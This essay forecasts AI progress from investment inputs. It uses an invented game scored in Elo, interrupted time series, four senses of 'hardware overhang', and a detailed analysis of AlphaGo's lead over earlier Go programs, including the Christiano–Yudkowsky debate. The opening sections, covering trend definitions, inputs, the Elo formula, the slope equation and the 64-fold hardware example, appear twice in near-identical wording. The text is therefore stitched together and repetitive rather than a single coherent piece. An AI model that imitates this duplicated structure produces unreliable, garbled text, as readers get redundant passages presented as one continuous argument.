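# Forecasting AI progress when investment in a problem rises: hardware overhang and step changes

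## What a progress trend measures and what can lift it

AI forecasters often start from a progress trend, which is the line that best fits the top result on some measure over time, such as the strength of the best Go program each year. They extend the line to get a forecast. Crude methods like this do fairly well in technology forecasting. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) reviewed the literature on technology forecasting and found that quantitative forecasts generally beat qualitative ones, and that a simple exponential trend fits progress in a surprisingly wide range of technologies.

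Each point on a graph of progress was produced by a team of a certain size with a certain amount of time, data and hardware, but the graph usually shows only the result and the date. If every point came from one or two enthusiasts with a modest machine, the trend line forecasts what people with similar resources will manage next year. A company with a large team and a cluster of processors can get results years ahead of that trend, even if nothing about the problem or the nature of research has changed.

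In March 2016, Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, wrote *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) about Google DeepMind's Go program, which had beaten the European champion. He allowed that the win may have come a few years ahead of schedule. But he argued that forecasters could always have expected some improvement over a trend built on small teams, little data and little hardware once somebody put far more people, data and hardware into the problem. He added that hardly anyone was modelling such trends with the inputs included, so "breakthroughs" looked more surprising than they should have.

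The argument also requires that a rich newcomer's extra spending raise performance, and sometimes extra spending seems to do very little. *Superintelligence 6*, a post written for an online reading group, compared public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of progress in the technology. There was little visible relationship, and some of the progress curves were almost straight. This is one example, chosen for convenience and examined briefly, but it is enough to show that forecasters can't assume a surge in funding will produce a jump in results. They need to know what the money buys and how much each purchase improves performance.

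### Effort, data, hardware and algorithms

*Effort* is the work that researchers and engineers put into the problem. Brundage's 2015 paper suggests measuring it in research years adjusted for quality, or using funding as a stand-in, as studies of clean energy do. Neither measure is fully satisfactory, because some research has to happen in sequence. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, wrote in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) that 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten.

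*Data* means the examples a system learns from, such as records of games between strong players. *Hardware* means the processors a project uses and how long it runs them, during both training and use. In this sense, a Go program that gets five minutes a move has more hardware than the same program with two seconds.

*Algorithmic progress* is better performance from the same hardware and data. People often call it "software progress", but that phrase can cover more. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a modelling paper from the research organisation Forethought, assumes that half of recent AI progress comes from more computing power and half from better software. It counts everything other than additional computing power as software, including data and fine-tuning, so algorithmic progress would account for less than half of the total.

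Once these inputs are considered, there is no single state of the art. Brundage prefers to speak of several "states of the art", such as the best performance on an ordinary consumer's computer and the best on the world's largest cluster. Each has its own trend, and a jump from the consumer trend to the cluster trend is easy to mistake for a sudden advance within a single trend.

### The Elo scale

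To say how much an input is worth, one needs a scale on which gains can be added up. For games the usual choice is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, or about three wins in four. Rearranged, the formula gives odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, so every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, wherever on the scale the two players stand. Ratings have no absolute meaning, though. They compare players within one pool, and a rating from one Go server cannot be set beside a rating from another without matches that connect the two.

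### From inputs to a slope

Performance depends on effort, data, hardware and the algorithms available. The simplest way to write this down assumes that each doubling of an input adds a fixed number of points:

performance = A + a·log₂(effort) + b·log₂(data) + c·log₂(hardware)

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the returns to each input, in points per doubling with the other inputs fixed, and A is the contribution of algorithms. Researchers raise performance largely by finding better algorithms, so the effort term and A could count the same gain twice. To avoid this, A covers only the methods that reach a project from the rest of the field, and the effort term covers what the project's own staff add.

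Now let time pass. Each input grows at its usual rate, so the slope of the trend is

slope = a × (doublings of effort per year) + b × (doublings of data per year) + c × (doublings of hardware per year) + (yearly gain in A)

An invented game shows what this does. Suppose its best programs have improved by 90 Elo a year, made up as follows.

| Source of progress | Elo per doubling | Doublings per year | Elo per year |
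|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Data | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Effort | 20 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Algorithms from the wider field | | | 30 |
| Total | | | 90 |

A company takes up the game with 64 times the hardware of the best existing project, the same algorithms, the same data and no more staff. That is six doublings of hardware at 60 Elo each, so the company gains 360 Elo. On a trend of 90 Elo a year, this is four years of progress at once, and the new program should score about 89% against the old champion. In general, multiplying hardware by *k* gives a jump of c·log₂(k) / slope years, where c is the Elo gained per doubling and slope is the trend in Elo per year.

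Small projects would have needed eight years to reach 64 times the hardware at their usual pace. The jump is only four years because hardware supplied half of the slope, and the other half, from algorithms, doesn't speed up when someone buys processors. I assumed an exact half for this example, but that share is consistent with a 2013 study by Katja Grace, cited by Brundage, which found that across several domains algorithms had contributed between 50% and 100% as much improvement as hardware.

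## What a progress trend measures and what can lift it

AI forecasters often start from a progress trend, the line that best fits the top result on some measure over time, such as the strength of the best Go program each year. They extend the line to make a forecast. This method is crude but does fairly well. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed the literature on technology forecasting and found that quantitative forecasts generally beat qualitative ones, and that a simple exponential trend often fits progress surprisingly well across a wide range of technologies.

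Each point on such a graph reflects the work of a team of a certain size, using a certain amount of time, data and hardware, but the graph usually shows only the result and the date. If every point came from one or two enthusiasts with a modest machine, the line forecasts what a similar effort will achieve next year. A company that enters the field with a large team and a cluster of processors can get results years ahead of that line, even if the problem and the nature of research haven't changed.

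In March 2016, Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, made this argument about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten a European Go champion. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) allowed that the win may have come a few years ahead of schedule. But he argued that forecasters could always have expected some improvement over a trend built on small teams, little data and little hardware once somebody put much more of all three into the problem. He added that hardly anyone was modelling such trends rigorously, so "breakthroughs" might seem more surprising than they should.

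A rich newcomer can cause a jump in progress only if its extra spending raises performance, and sometimes extra spending seems to do very little. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group, compared public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of progress in the technology. The two showed little relationship, and some of the progress curves were almost straight. This is a single example, examined briefly, but it is a reason not to infer a jump in results from a surge in funding alone. A forecaster also has to know what the money buys and how much each purchase improves performance.

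### Effort, data, hardware and algorithms

*Effort* is the work that researchers and engineers put into the problem. Brundage (2015) suggests measuring it in research years adjusted for quality, or using funding as a stand-in, as studies of clean energy do. Neither measure is fully satisfactory, because some research has to happen in sequence. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Anders Sandberg (2010) doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working on the same thing for ten years.

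*Data* means the examples a system learns from, such as records of games between strong players. *Hardware* means the processors a project uses and how long it runs them, both while the system learns and while it performs. By this definition, a Go program given five minutes a move has more hardware than the same program given two seconds.

*Algorithmic progress* is better performance from the same hardware and data. People often call it "software progress", but that phrase can cover more. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a modelling paper from the research organisation Forethought, assumes that half of recent AI progress comes from more computing power and half from better software. It counts everything other than additional computing power as software, including data and fine-tuning, so treating the whole software half as algorithmic progress would overstate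 algorithmic progress.

The state of the art depends on the inputs used. Brundage prefers to speak of "states of the art", such as the best performance on an ordinary consumer's computer and the best on the world's largest cluster. Each has its own trend, and a step from the lower trend to the higher one is easy to mistake for a sudden advance in methods.

### The Elo scale

To say how much an input is worth, one needs a scale on which gains add up. For games the usual choice is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

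E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, or about three wins in four. Leaving draws aside, the odds on the stronger player are 10^(d/400) to 1, so every 400 points multiplies them by ten, wherever on the scale the two players stand. Ratings have no absolute meaning, though. They compare players within one pool, and a rating from one Go server means little beside a rating from another unless some players have competed on both.

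### From inputs to a slope

Performance depends on effort, data, hardware and the algorithms available. The simplest way to write this down assumes that each doubling of an input adds a fixed number of points:

performance = A + a·log₂(effort) + b·log₂(data) + c·log₂(hardware)

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the returns to each input, in points per doubling while the other inputs stay fixed, and A is the contribution of algorithms. Researchers raise performance largely by finding better algorithms, so the same gain could be counted under both effort and A. To avoid this, A covers the methods that reach a project from the rest of the field, and the effort term covers what the project's own staff add.

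Now let time pass. Each input grows at its usual rate, and the slope of the trend is

slope = a × (doublings of effort per year) + b × (doublings of data per year) + c × (doublings of hardware per year) + (yearly gain in A)

An invented game shows how this works. Suppose its best programs have improved by 90 Elo a year, made up as follows.

| Source of progress | Elo per doubling | Doublings per year | Elo per year |
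|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Data | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Effort | 20 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Algorithms from the wider field | n/a | n/a | 30 |
| Total | | | 90 |

If a company takes up the game with 64 times the hardware of the best existing project, but the same algorithms, the same data and no more staff, it gets six doublings of hardware. At 60 Elo per doubling, it gains 360 Elo. On a trend of 90 Elo a year, that is four years of progress at once, and the new program should score about 89% against the old champion. In general, multiplying hardware by *k* gives a jump of c·log₂(k) / slope years, where c is the Elo gained per doubling and slope is the trend in Elo per year.

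Small projects would have needed eight years at their usual pace to reach 64 times the hardware. The jump is only four years because hardware supplied half of the slope, and buying processors doesn't increase the other half. That share is plausible, since Brundage cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace which found that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much improvement as hardware in several domains.

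Nobody could have predicted a four-year gain from the slope alone. If hardware in this game returned 15 Elo per doubling and algorithms made up the difference, the trend would still rise by 90 Elo a year, but the same purchase would add only 90 Elo, or one year of progress. The same investment can therefore produce very different gains in two fields with identical trends.

The simple sum also leaves out the ways that real returns depend on one another. Brundage describes several of these links. Faster processors let researchers train larger neural networks on larger data sets, so hardware is worth more to a project that can also get data. Additional machines may add little until someone has written software to spread one program across them. Hardware also lets researchers run more experiments, which speeds up the search for algorithms, so part of a cluster's benefit comes later and looks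 like the result of researchers' ingenuity. The sum is good enough for a first estimate, provided the forecaster remembers that *c* was measured with particular algorithms and over a particular range.

### What a break in the trend looks like

A result far above the line can be the start of quite different futures. Statisticians who study interventions, on Covid-19 for example, have a standard way to tell the possibilities apart, the interrupted time series. In the version that *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* sets out, the model is

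Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t − T)D + error

where T is the date of the break and D is 0 before it and 1 after it. The old slope is β₁. The step at the break is β₂, and β₃ is the change in slope that follows. Both are measured against the old line, extended past the break as if nothing had happened. A jump expressed in years is then β₂/β₁, which in the invented game is 360/90.

The table follows the same game through four kinds of break, with the best program's lead over the extended old line in Elo.

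| Kind of break | On the graph | At the break | 2 years later | 4 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | A step up, then a line parallel to the old one | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Slope change | A bend with no step | 0 | 180 | 360 |
| Jump with slope change | A step up, then a steeper line | 360 | 540 | 720 |
| Pulled-forward progress | A step up, then a plateau until the old line catches up | 360 | 180 | 0 |

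These cases differ mostly in what happens to spending afterwards. If the company keeps competing with 64 times the hardware of the small projects, its line runs parallel to theirs. If it wins its match and disbands the team, the record stays flat for four years until the small projects catch up, and the trend then continues as if the company had never taken part. The steeper line appears when investors start to increase hardware three times as fast as before. Hardware then adds 135 Elo a year instead of 45, and the total slope doubles to 180. This faster growth can start from a small base, without a step, or follow a large first purchase.

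Pulled-forward progress may not follow such a neat pattern. If the slope fell from 90 to 60 Elo a year after the jump, the lead would shrink by 30 Elo a year and disappear only after twelve years, long enough for most people to mistake it for a permanent gain.

On the day of the jump, the single point above the line gives a rough value for β₂, the change in level, but no information about β₃, the change in slope, which takes several later results to estimate. Analysts also commonly fix one of the two at zero before fitting, which can decide by accident whether the jump is read as a change in level or in slope. *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* notes that this choice depends on the effect the analyst expects. So in the first months after a surprising result, the investor's plans are better evidence about the next few years than the graph.

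### Four meanings of "hardware overhang"

The 64-fold purchase was possible because the hardware existed and nobody had used it for the game. The term "hardware overhang" comes from an argument about what happens after someone builds AI as capable as a human, but many writers would also use it for this case.

Sandberg and Carl Shulman presented that argument at a conference in Munich in 2010, in the paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford, leaving little computing power for more copies. If hardware becomes ample but the software takes decades longer, computers will be far better than the right program needs by the time somebody finds it, and its owners can run many copies, or faster and larger versions, at once. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang"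 and concluded, counterintuitively, that people who are pessimistic about software should expect AI to come late and then very suddenly.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in 2012, meaning a surplus of cheap computing power, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) used the phrase in the same sense in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then gave the idea its widest circulation in *Superintelligence* (2014). He reserved "hardware overhang" for the capacity to run vast numbers of copies of a system at great speed, and added two related terms. A *content overhang* is existing material, such as the internet, that a system could absorb once it could read. An *algorithm overhang*, which he thought less likely, is a set of improvements already designed but not yet used.

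The term has since taken on more meanings. The post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that its author's friends gave different definitions when asked, and recommends avoiding the term or defining it each time it is used. Four senses matter for forecasting.

**A project uses little of the hardware it could have.** The invented game uses this sense of overhang, and the *Taboo* post favors a similar definition, that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. The size of the overhang depends on how little hardware existing projects use. In Bostrom's example, a program that runs on a personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, whereas enlarging one that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more.

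A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objected that overhangs like this should be rare, because a project would already be using a lot of hardware if it were cheap and helpful. This is a good objection for human-level AI, where fortunes are at stake, but a weaker one for a board game that interests a few programmers and no company. Hardware that would help with such a game can go unused for years because nobody who could pay for it cares, so forecasters should look for neglected problems like this.

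**Better algorithms would get far more from existing hardware.** *Computing Overhang*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The computers of 1988 could therefore have solved the problem some 43,000 times faster if anyone had known the methods of 2003. Running a modern chess program on an old machine shows a similar effect. But we can't predict from this kind of overhang when progress will come, because the missing algorithm may be found next week or in fifteen years, whereas idle processors can be bought within months.

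**Enough hardware exists to run many copies once the software arrives.** Shulman and Sandberg use the term in this sense, and *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines it the same way. The page contrasts this with software that arrives while hardware is still expensive, so that the first powerful systems are expensive and stay rare. This sense concerns how many systems there are and how fast they work, so a graph of the best single system's score might show nothing unusual even if the number of such systems rose from one to a million in a day.

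**Hardware accumulates during a pause.** If governments or companies hold back AI training while chip makers keep improving their chips, the gap between the hardware developers use and the hardware they could use widens each year. This gap is called a pause overhang. In the invented game, a two-year freeze on the hardware that projects may use would leave one and a half doublings unused at the end, worth 90 Elo or one year of ordinary progress. That figure assumes that chips keep improving at the old rate during the freeze, which they might not if chip makers lose some of their buyers.

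## Identifying the inputs behind a trend: computer Go before and after AlphaGo

A forecaster who wants to use inputs has to find out, for each point on the trend, who worked on the program, what data they had, which machines trained it and which ran it. Go is a good case to learn from because people have ranked Go programs for decades, and DeepMind published ratings for many versions of AlphaGo alongside their hardware.

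Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. A weaker player can start with several extra stones on the board, so players measure differences in skill in stones. Amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu, for a beginner, to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to 7 dan, with roughly one stone between neighbouring ranks. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps. Most of the programs' ranks below come from KGS, an online server where people and programs play each other.

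### One stone a year

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that Go programs gained about one stone a year for three decades, based on contest results, KGS ranks and estimates by people in the field. Progress was uneven. In one contest, programs played strong teenagers for prizes at smaller and smaller handicaps. The record fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, and in another three years it didn't change.

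The developers are the easiest input to list. Individuals or pairs wrote most of the programs that Grace names, including Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi, and university groups wrote the rest.

Hardware is much harder to identify. Owners could connect any machine to KGS, and Grace notes that they tended to use better ones for important contests. A record of matches between humans and programs, computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, plots results from two-core laptops in November 2014 alongside those from the 1,202 processors that AlphaGo used eleven months later. Grace could still estimate the average effect of hardware. In published experiments with Go programs, each doubling of computation added around 100 Elo, with smaller gains at higher levels. That is consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the trend.

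A bigger machine helps only if the program can use it. Faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info. Then programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which tests a move by playing many quick, partly random games, called rollouts, from the resulting position, and spends more time on the moves that turn out well. More processors allow more rollouts, so extra hardware became valuable. An inventory should therefore record both the machine's size and what the methods of the day could do with it.

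By 2011, Zen had reached 5 dan on KGS running on a 26-core cluster, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. Four years later its best rank was only 6 dan. But progress picked up shortly before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, when programmers began adding neural networks trained to predict strong players' moves.

Facebook's program, darkforest, is the best documented of these. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, trained a network to predict the next three moves instead of one. This barely improved its accuracy on the next move but made it a much better player. It won 73% of its games against Pachi at a demanding setting, while a comparable network from an earlier research project had won 11%. It held a 3 dan rank on KGS without any search. A version called darkfmcts3 added tree search and ran on 44 graphics processors (GPUs), chips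 that suit neural networks because they do many calculations at once. It held a 5 dan rank, roughly level with the best programs apart from AlphaGo.

According to Brundage, Facebook's program improved by two or three dan within a few months. Zen improved too, and an experimental version with neural networks briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Anyone who updated the trend that month would have seen it rising again, which makes AlphaGo's lead look slightly smaller.

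### AlphaGo's inputs

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. Its *policy network* suggests promising moves, so the search spends less time on bad ones. Its *value network* estimates who will win from a given position, without playing the game out. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained the policy network to predict experts' moves, improved a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and then trained the value network on games played by the improved copy (*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, 2016).

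Brundage counts 15 to 20 people on the AlphaGo team, and the AlphaGo paper has 20 authors. He knew of no earlier Go program with a team near that size. The team was also experienced, since David Silver and Aja Huang had both worked on computer Go for years.

DeepMind used 160,000 games between strong players on KGS. Brundage suspected that this collection had helped AlphaGo, but he hadn't compared it with what other programs used. Facebook's two researchers had about 170,000 KGS games, and they trained their strongest network on roughly 80,000 games that included professional play. So access to human games can't explain much of the difference between AlphaGo and Facebook's program.

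DeepMind also generated 30 million games of self-play to train the value network. These data came from running processors, so a forecaster who counts both the data and the hardware that generated them counts one input twice.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo for about 29 days in all on 50 GPUs, or 1,450 GPU-days, not counting the generation of self-play games. Tian and Zhu trained their network on four GPUs for around two weeks, or 56 GPU-days. If the processors were roughly alike, DeepMind used about 26 times as much computation for training.

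DeepMind then measured how strength varied with the hardware AlphaGo had while playing.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi | 16 | 0 | 1,298 |
| Zen | 8 | 0 | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, several machines | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| AlphaGo, several machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
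| AlphaGo, several machines | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The scale is anchored to the rating of Fan Hui, the European champion, at 2,908. The version with 176 GPUs beat him 5–0 in October 2015. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because AlphaGo had two seconds a move in the hardware study, while Zen and Crazy Stone had five in their tournament.

### How much of the lead came from hardware

Brundage drew attention to the version of AlphaGo that ran on one GPU. It rated 252 points above Crazy Stone, a lead he considered slight, and he wasn't sure it would beat the newest Zen. Adding hardware was enough to take AlphaGo from there to professional strength. He concluded that AlphaGo was probably stronger than earlier programs on equal hardware, but by much less than the headline comparison suggested.

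His argument can be quantified using the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which led Crazy Stone by 1,211 points. If the first 252 points came from better methods and the rest from hardware, hardware supplied 79% of the lead.

But the answer changes if one starts from the ordinary single-machine version with eight GPUs. It led Crazy Stone by 961 points, and moving to a cluster added only 250, so hardware accounts for 21% of the cluster version's lead. The two calculations differ in how they count the 709 points that AlphaGo gained when it went from one GPU to eight. That gain required both the networks and the processors, because Crazy Stone couldn't have used the GPUs at all and AlphaGo's networks were much less useful without enough of them.

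Several results suggest that hardware was not the main reason for AlphaGo's strength. In one test, Silver and colleagues ran AlphaGo with both neural networks switched off, on the 48 CPUs the full version used. Its rating was 1,457, well below that of Crazy Stone running on 32 CPUs. This version was never meant to compete, but its low rating shows that the hardware alone wasn't enough to make AlphaGo strong.

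Facebook's program, darkfmcts3, is an even better comparison. At its largest, it used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as single-machine AlphaGo, though fewer CPUs. It was about as strong as Zen and Crazy Stone, while AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against the other programs in DeepMind's tournament. darkfmcts3 and AlphaGo never played each other, so the gap in strength between them is uncertain, but darkfmcts3 clearly didn't lack GPUs during play.

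Running Crazy Stone on a cluster would have closed less than half of AlphaGo's lead. Going from its 32 CPUs to 1,202 is 5.2 doublings, which would add 520 points at Grace's 100 Elo per doubling. Even that is too high, because the gains shrink at higher levels and clusters use their processors less efficiently.

Huang (2016) announced AlphaGo on a mailing list for Go programmers. Petr Baudis, who co-wrote the Go program Pachi, replied that huge computing resources were a big part of AlphaGo's success, but that hardware was hard to use well: "it's not just a matter of throwing it at the problem". Go programmers had learned this from earlier attempts to run tree search on clusters. Baudis thought DeepMind had undersold how well its approach used extra computation during training.

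The estimate of hardware's contribution also depends heavily on a single step in the table. Going from one GPU to two added 557 points, more than half of the entire range from 2,181 to 3,168, while going from two to eight added 152. The weakest version was probably short of GPU time, with 40 search threads waiting for one processor to evaluate their positions. Almost any serious team would have bought a second GPU, so treating the whole range as the effect of a large budget is misleading.

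### Several states of the art

Brundage proposed tracking a separate state of the art for each level of inputs. In his 2015 paper, he asks forecasters to state the hardware, data and human effort behind a result, with numbers where possible. He would also count a result as more progress if it needed less expert tuning, so a program that a novice can apply to a new problem would be a greater advance than an equally strong one that takes a graduate student months to adapt.

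For hardware, the Go record in early 2016 looks like this.

| Hardware while playing | Earlier program | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| One machine, no GPUs | Crazy Stone, 1,929 Elo | 1,457 Elo, networks off |
| One machine, a few GPUs | darkforest, no comparable rating | 2,738 to 2,890 Elo |
| Cluster with dozens of GPUs or more | darkfmcts3, 5 dan on KGS | 2,937 to 3,168 Elo |

Only the top row has a long history. The other two have no earlier trend to extend, because almost nobody had tried. This limits Brundage's proposal. A forecaster who expects a company to enter the field with a cluster needs the trend for clusters, and in a neglected field that trend usually doesn't exist yet. The best substitute is to run existing programs on more hardware and see how they scale, as Brundage suggested doing with Crazy Stone and Zen.

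He made a projection of this kind for AlphaGo's match in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. He plotted AlphaGo's Elo rating against its number of GPUs. DeepMind's hardware study had allowed two seconds a move, so he extended the line by 7.2 doublings, or 150 times as much computation, to approximate five minutes a move. The line reached about 3,500, close to Lee's level.

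The projection requires AlphaGo to gain 46 Elo per doubling to get from the largest version's 3,168 to 3,500, which is less than the 54 per doubling it had gained between 8 and 280 GPUs. Brundage acknowledged that returns could have fallen further at higher levels, but pointed out that a naive model is often better than no model.

AlphaGo won the match 4–1, but this only weakly supports the projection. DeepMind had kept improving the program, so the match didn't test the older version with more time to think. Andy Okun, reporting from a Go summit in China in 2017, relayed DeepMind's estimate that the version that played Lee could give the version that played Fan Hui three stones.

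Drawing on the hardware study, Brundage also suggested that if the project had started 10 or 20 years later, the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman strength in one leap, because much more hardware would have been available. Ten or 20 years earlier, they would probably have fallen short. Few people followed up on his proposal. Four years later, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) listed some simple extrapolations and said there had been few efforts to model AI progress.

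### What forecasters had expected

DeepMind's paper said that people had believed a win over a professional was at least a decade away. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had made a similar estimate in *Wired*. But when Brundage asked Michael Bowling in early 2015 how long superhuman Go would take, Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, gave it a maximum of five years. Alex Champandard, who works on AI for games, recalled that experts at a gathering around the same time had agreed that Google or another company could speed up progress in Go with a concerted effort. Theirs is the most useful of these forecasts because they identified the input that was about to change, which was the effort companies put into Go.

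Brundage used these examples to argue that the pessimistic quotes were cherry-picked. He may well be right, but he also chose his examples after the event, and nobody had surveyed the field properly.

The Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita made a more systematic forecast in 2011. He extended the trend and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years. If Lee's defeat in 2016 marks that point, he was off by one year. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, which makes the error two years.

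The figures above give a similar date. Zen was at 5 dan in 2011, and at a gain of one stone a year it would have reached 9 dan in 2015, a rank that computer-go.info treats as equal to a 9-dan professional.

This is impressive, but Yamashita's date was too early. Programs fell behind his line after 2011, and then AlphaGo more than made up the difference. As Brundage acknowledged, a forecaster who redid the calculation in early 2015 would probably have chosen a later date, which would have been a worse forecast. AlphaGo can therefore be years ahead of a trend drawn in 2015 even though it arrived later than the 2011 trend predicted.

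### Christiano's accounting

In 2021, during a long written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to work out how far ahead of the trend DeepMind's Go programs had been. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly steadily, while Yudkowsky expected sudden leaps and considered AlphaGo an example that should have surprised Christiano.

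Christiano started with the earlier rate of improvement, one stone a year. Programs had reached 4 or 5 dan in 2012. He estimated that AlphaGo, about four years later, was four or five stones stronger, and that one of those stones came from using more hardware during play. By these figures, AlphaGo was hardly ahead of the earlier trend.

These figures are probably too low. DeepMind measured AlphaGo's lead against the 2015 versions of Crazy Stone and Zen, which had reached 6 dan, so the total should also include the one or two stones that programs had gained since 2012. At DeepMind's conversion of 230 Elo to a stone, the version that beat Fan Hui was another 5.3 stones ahead. The total gain was therefore six or seven stones in under four years, which put AlphaGo about three years ahead of the earlier trend, so Brundage's guess of "a few years" looks about right.

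Christiano thought the later programs were a better test, because the first AlphaGo was still improving quickly. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) announced that October, started from random play and learned entirely from games against itself. It beat an earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion, 100–0. AlphaZero used a similar approach for Go, chess and shogi. Christiano went through the calculation twice. He referred to AlphaZero, but his ratings came from the AlphaGo Zero paper.

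| | In stones | In Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Gain since 2012 | 12 or 13 stones | 3,200 points |
| Old rate of progress | 1 stone a year | 200 points a year |
| Lead over the old trend | 7 to 10 years | 11 years |
| Part due to hardware | About 3 years | At least 2 years |
| First estimate of what remains | About 6 years | 7 to 9 years |

After the first calculation, Christiano was willing to grant a lead of about five years over the nearest competition. After the second, he said five was too low, and then that his best guess, all things considered, was probably ten years. He agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5". He also admitted that he had understated how much of the progress came in reaching Lee Sedol's level.

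The size of the lead depends a good deal on the old rate of progress. At 200 Elo a year, 3,200 points is 16 years of progress, and about five years had passed since 2012, so the lead is about 11 years. If a stone a year means 230 Elo, 3,200 points is 14 years of progress and the lead is about nine years. These figures are too imprecise to distinguish a lead of eight years from one of ten, but only a large error would reduce ten years to two or three.

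Christiano attributes much less of the progress to hardware than Brundage does. For the first AlphaGo, he attributes about one stone to hardware, which matches the 250 points gained by moving from one machine to a cluster. He starts from a machine that already has eight GPUs, while Brundage starts from one GPU. For AlphaGo Zero, he attributes at least two of the 11 years to hardware used during play. This excludes training hardware, which DeepMind had far more of than its rivals, so two years is a minimum for hardware as a whole.

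The two men still agree on a good deal. Christiano also thought that the amount of engineering behind AlphaGo made its success less surprising, and that Go had seen very little investment before. A major part of his argument with Yudkowsky was whether large jumps happen only in such neglected problems, and answering that requires evidence from more than one game.

### Stones or Elo

Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress in Go. He asked what progress in chess would look like measured in handicap pawns. He said Elo was the obvious measure, and that anyone who recalculated everything in stones might have searched for a measure that made past events look predictable. He considered going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in four years an enormous leap, and he doubted that the early programs had really deserved their 5-dan ranks.

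Christiano replied that by a "stone" he meant the fixed number of Elo points that separates amateur players one stone apart. The graph he used was older than AlphaGo, so nobody had invented the trend after the event. Yudkowsky accepted the clarification about units.

Christiano has the stronger argument in this exchange. Grace published the figure of one stone a year in 2013, two years before AlphaGo's first win. And when Christiano calculated directly in Elo, the lead got larger, which would be surprising if he were looking for a flattering measure.

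Yudkowsky was right, however, to suspect that Elo ratings and handicap stones would give different distances among professionals. Lee Sedol's rating of about 3,500 is 1,571 points above Crazy Stone's, or nearly seven stones at 230 points each. In actual handicap games the gap was smaller. With a four-stone handicap, Zen beat a 9-dan professional in 2012 and Crazy Stone beat another in 2013. According to the University of Alberta's *computer go* page, top professionals still beat top programs that had a three-stone handicap just before AlphaGo. So the distance to the best humans was perhaps four real stones. A forecaster who measured the whole distance in real stones would make AlphaGo's achievement look much smaller than one who used Elo.

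DeepMind's handicap games are another check on the conversion. Crazy Stone's rating rose by 597 points when it received four stones, which under DeepMind's rules amounted to three free moves. That is about 200 points per free move, close to the yearly rate that Christiano used.

Elo has its own problems at this level. AlphaGo lost so rarely to other programs that games without a handicap give little information about the size of its lead. Christiano also warned that ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences at the top, because a program may learn to beat similar versions of itself by more than it would beat other opponents. Separate rating pools can also disagree. *Truth from Zero* (2017) compared two lists of top chess programs and found that ratings on one were nearly 200 points higher than on the other. It is sensible to choose a measure before the result arrives and then check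 the answer against a second one.

### What the inputs leave unexplained

After the match with Lee Sedol, AlphaGo kept improving while using less hardware to play. Okun reports that the version that played Ke Jie in 2017 ran on a single machine and needed a tenth of the computation of the version that played Lee. AlphaGo Zero then trained without human games. These gains can't be explained by more hardware during play or more human data, so they must have come from training hardware, the team's work and better methods.

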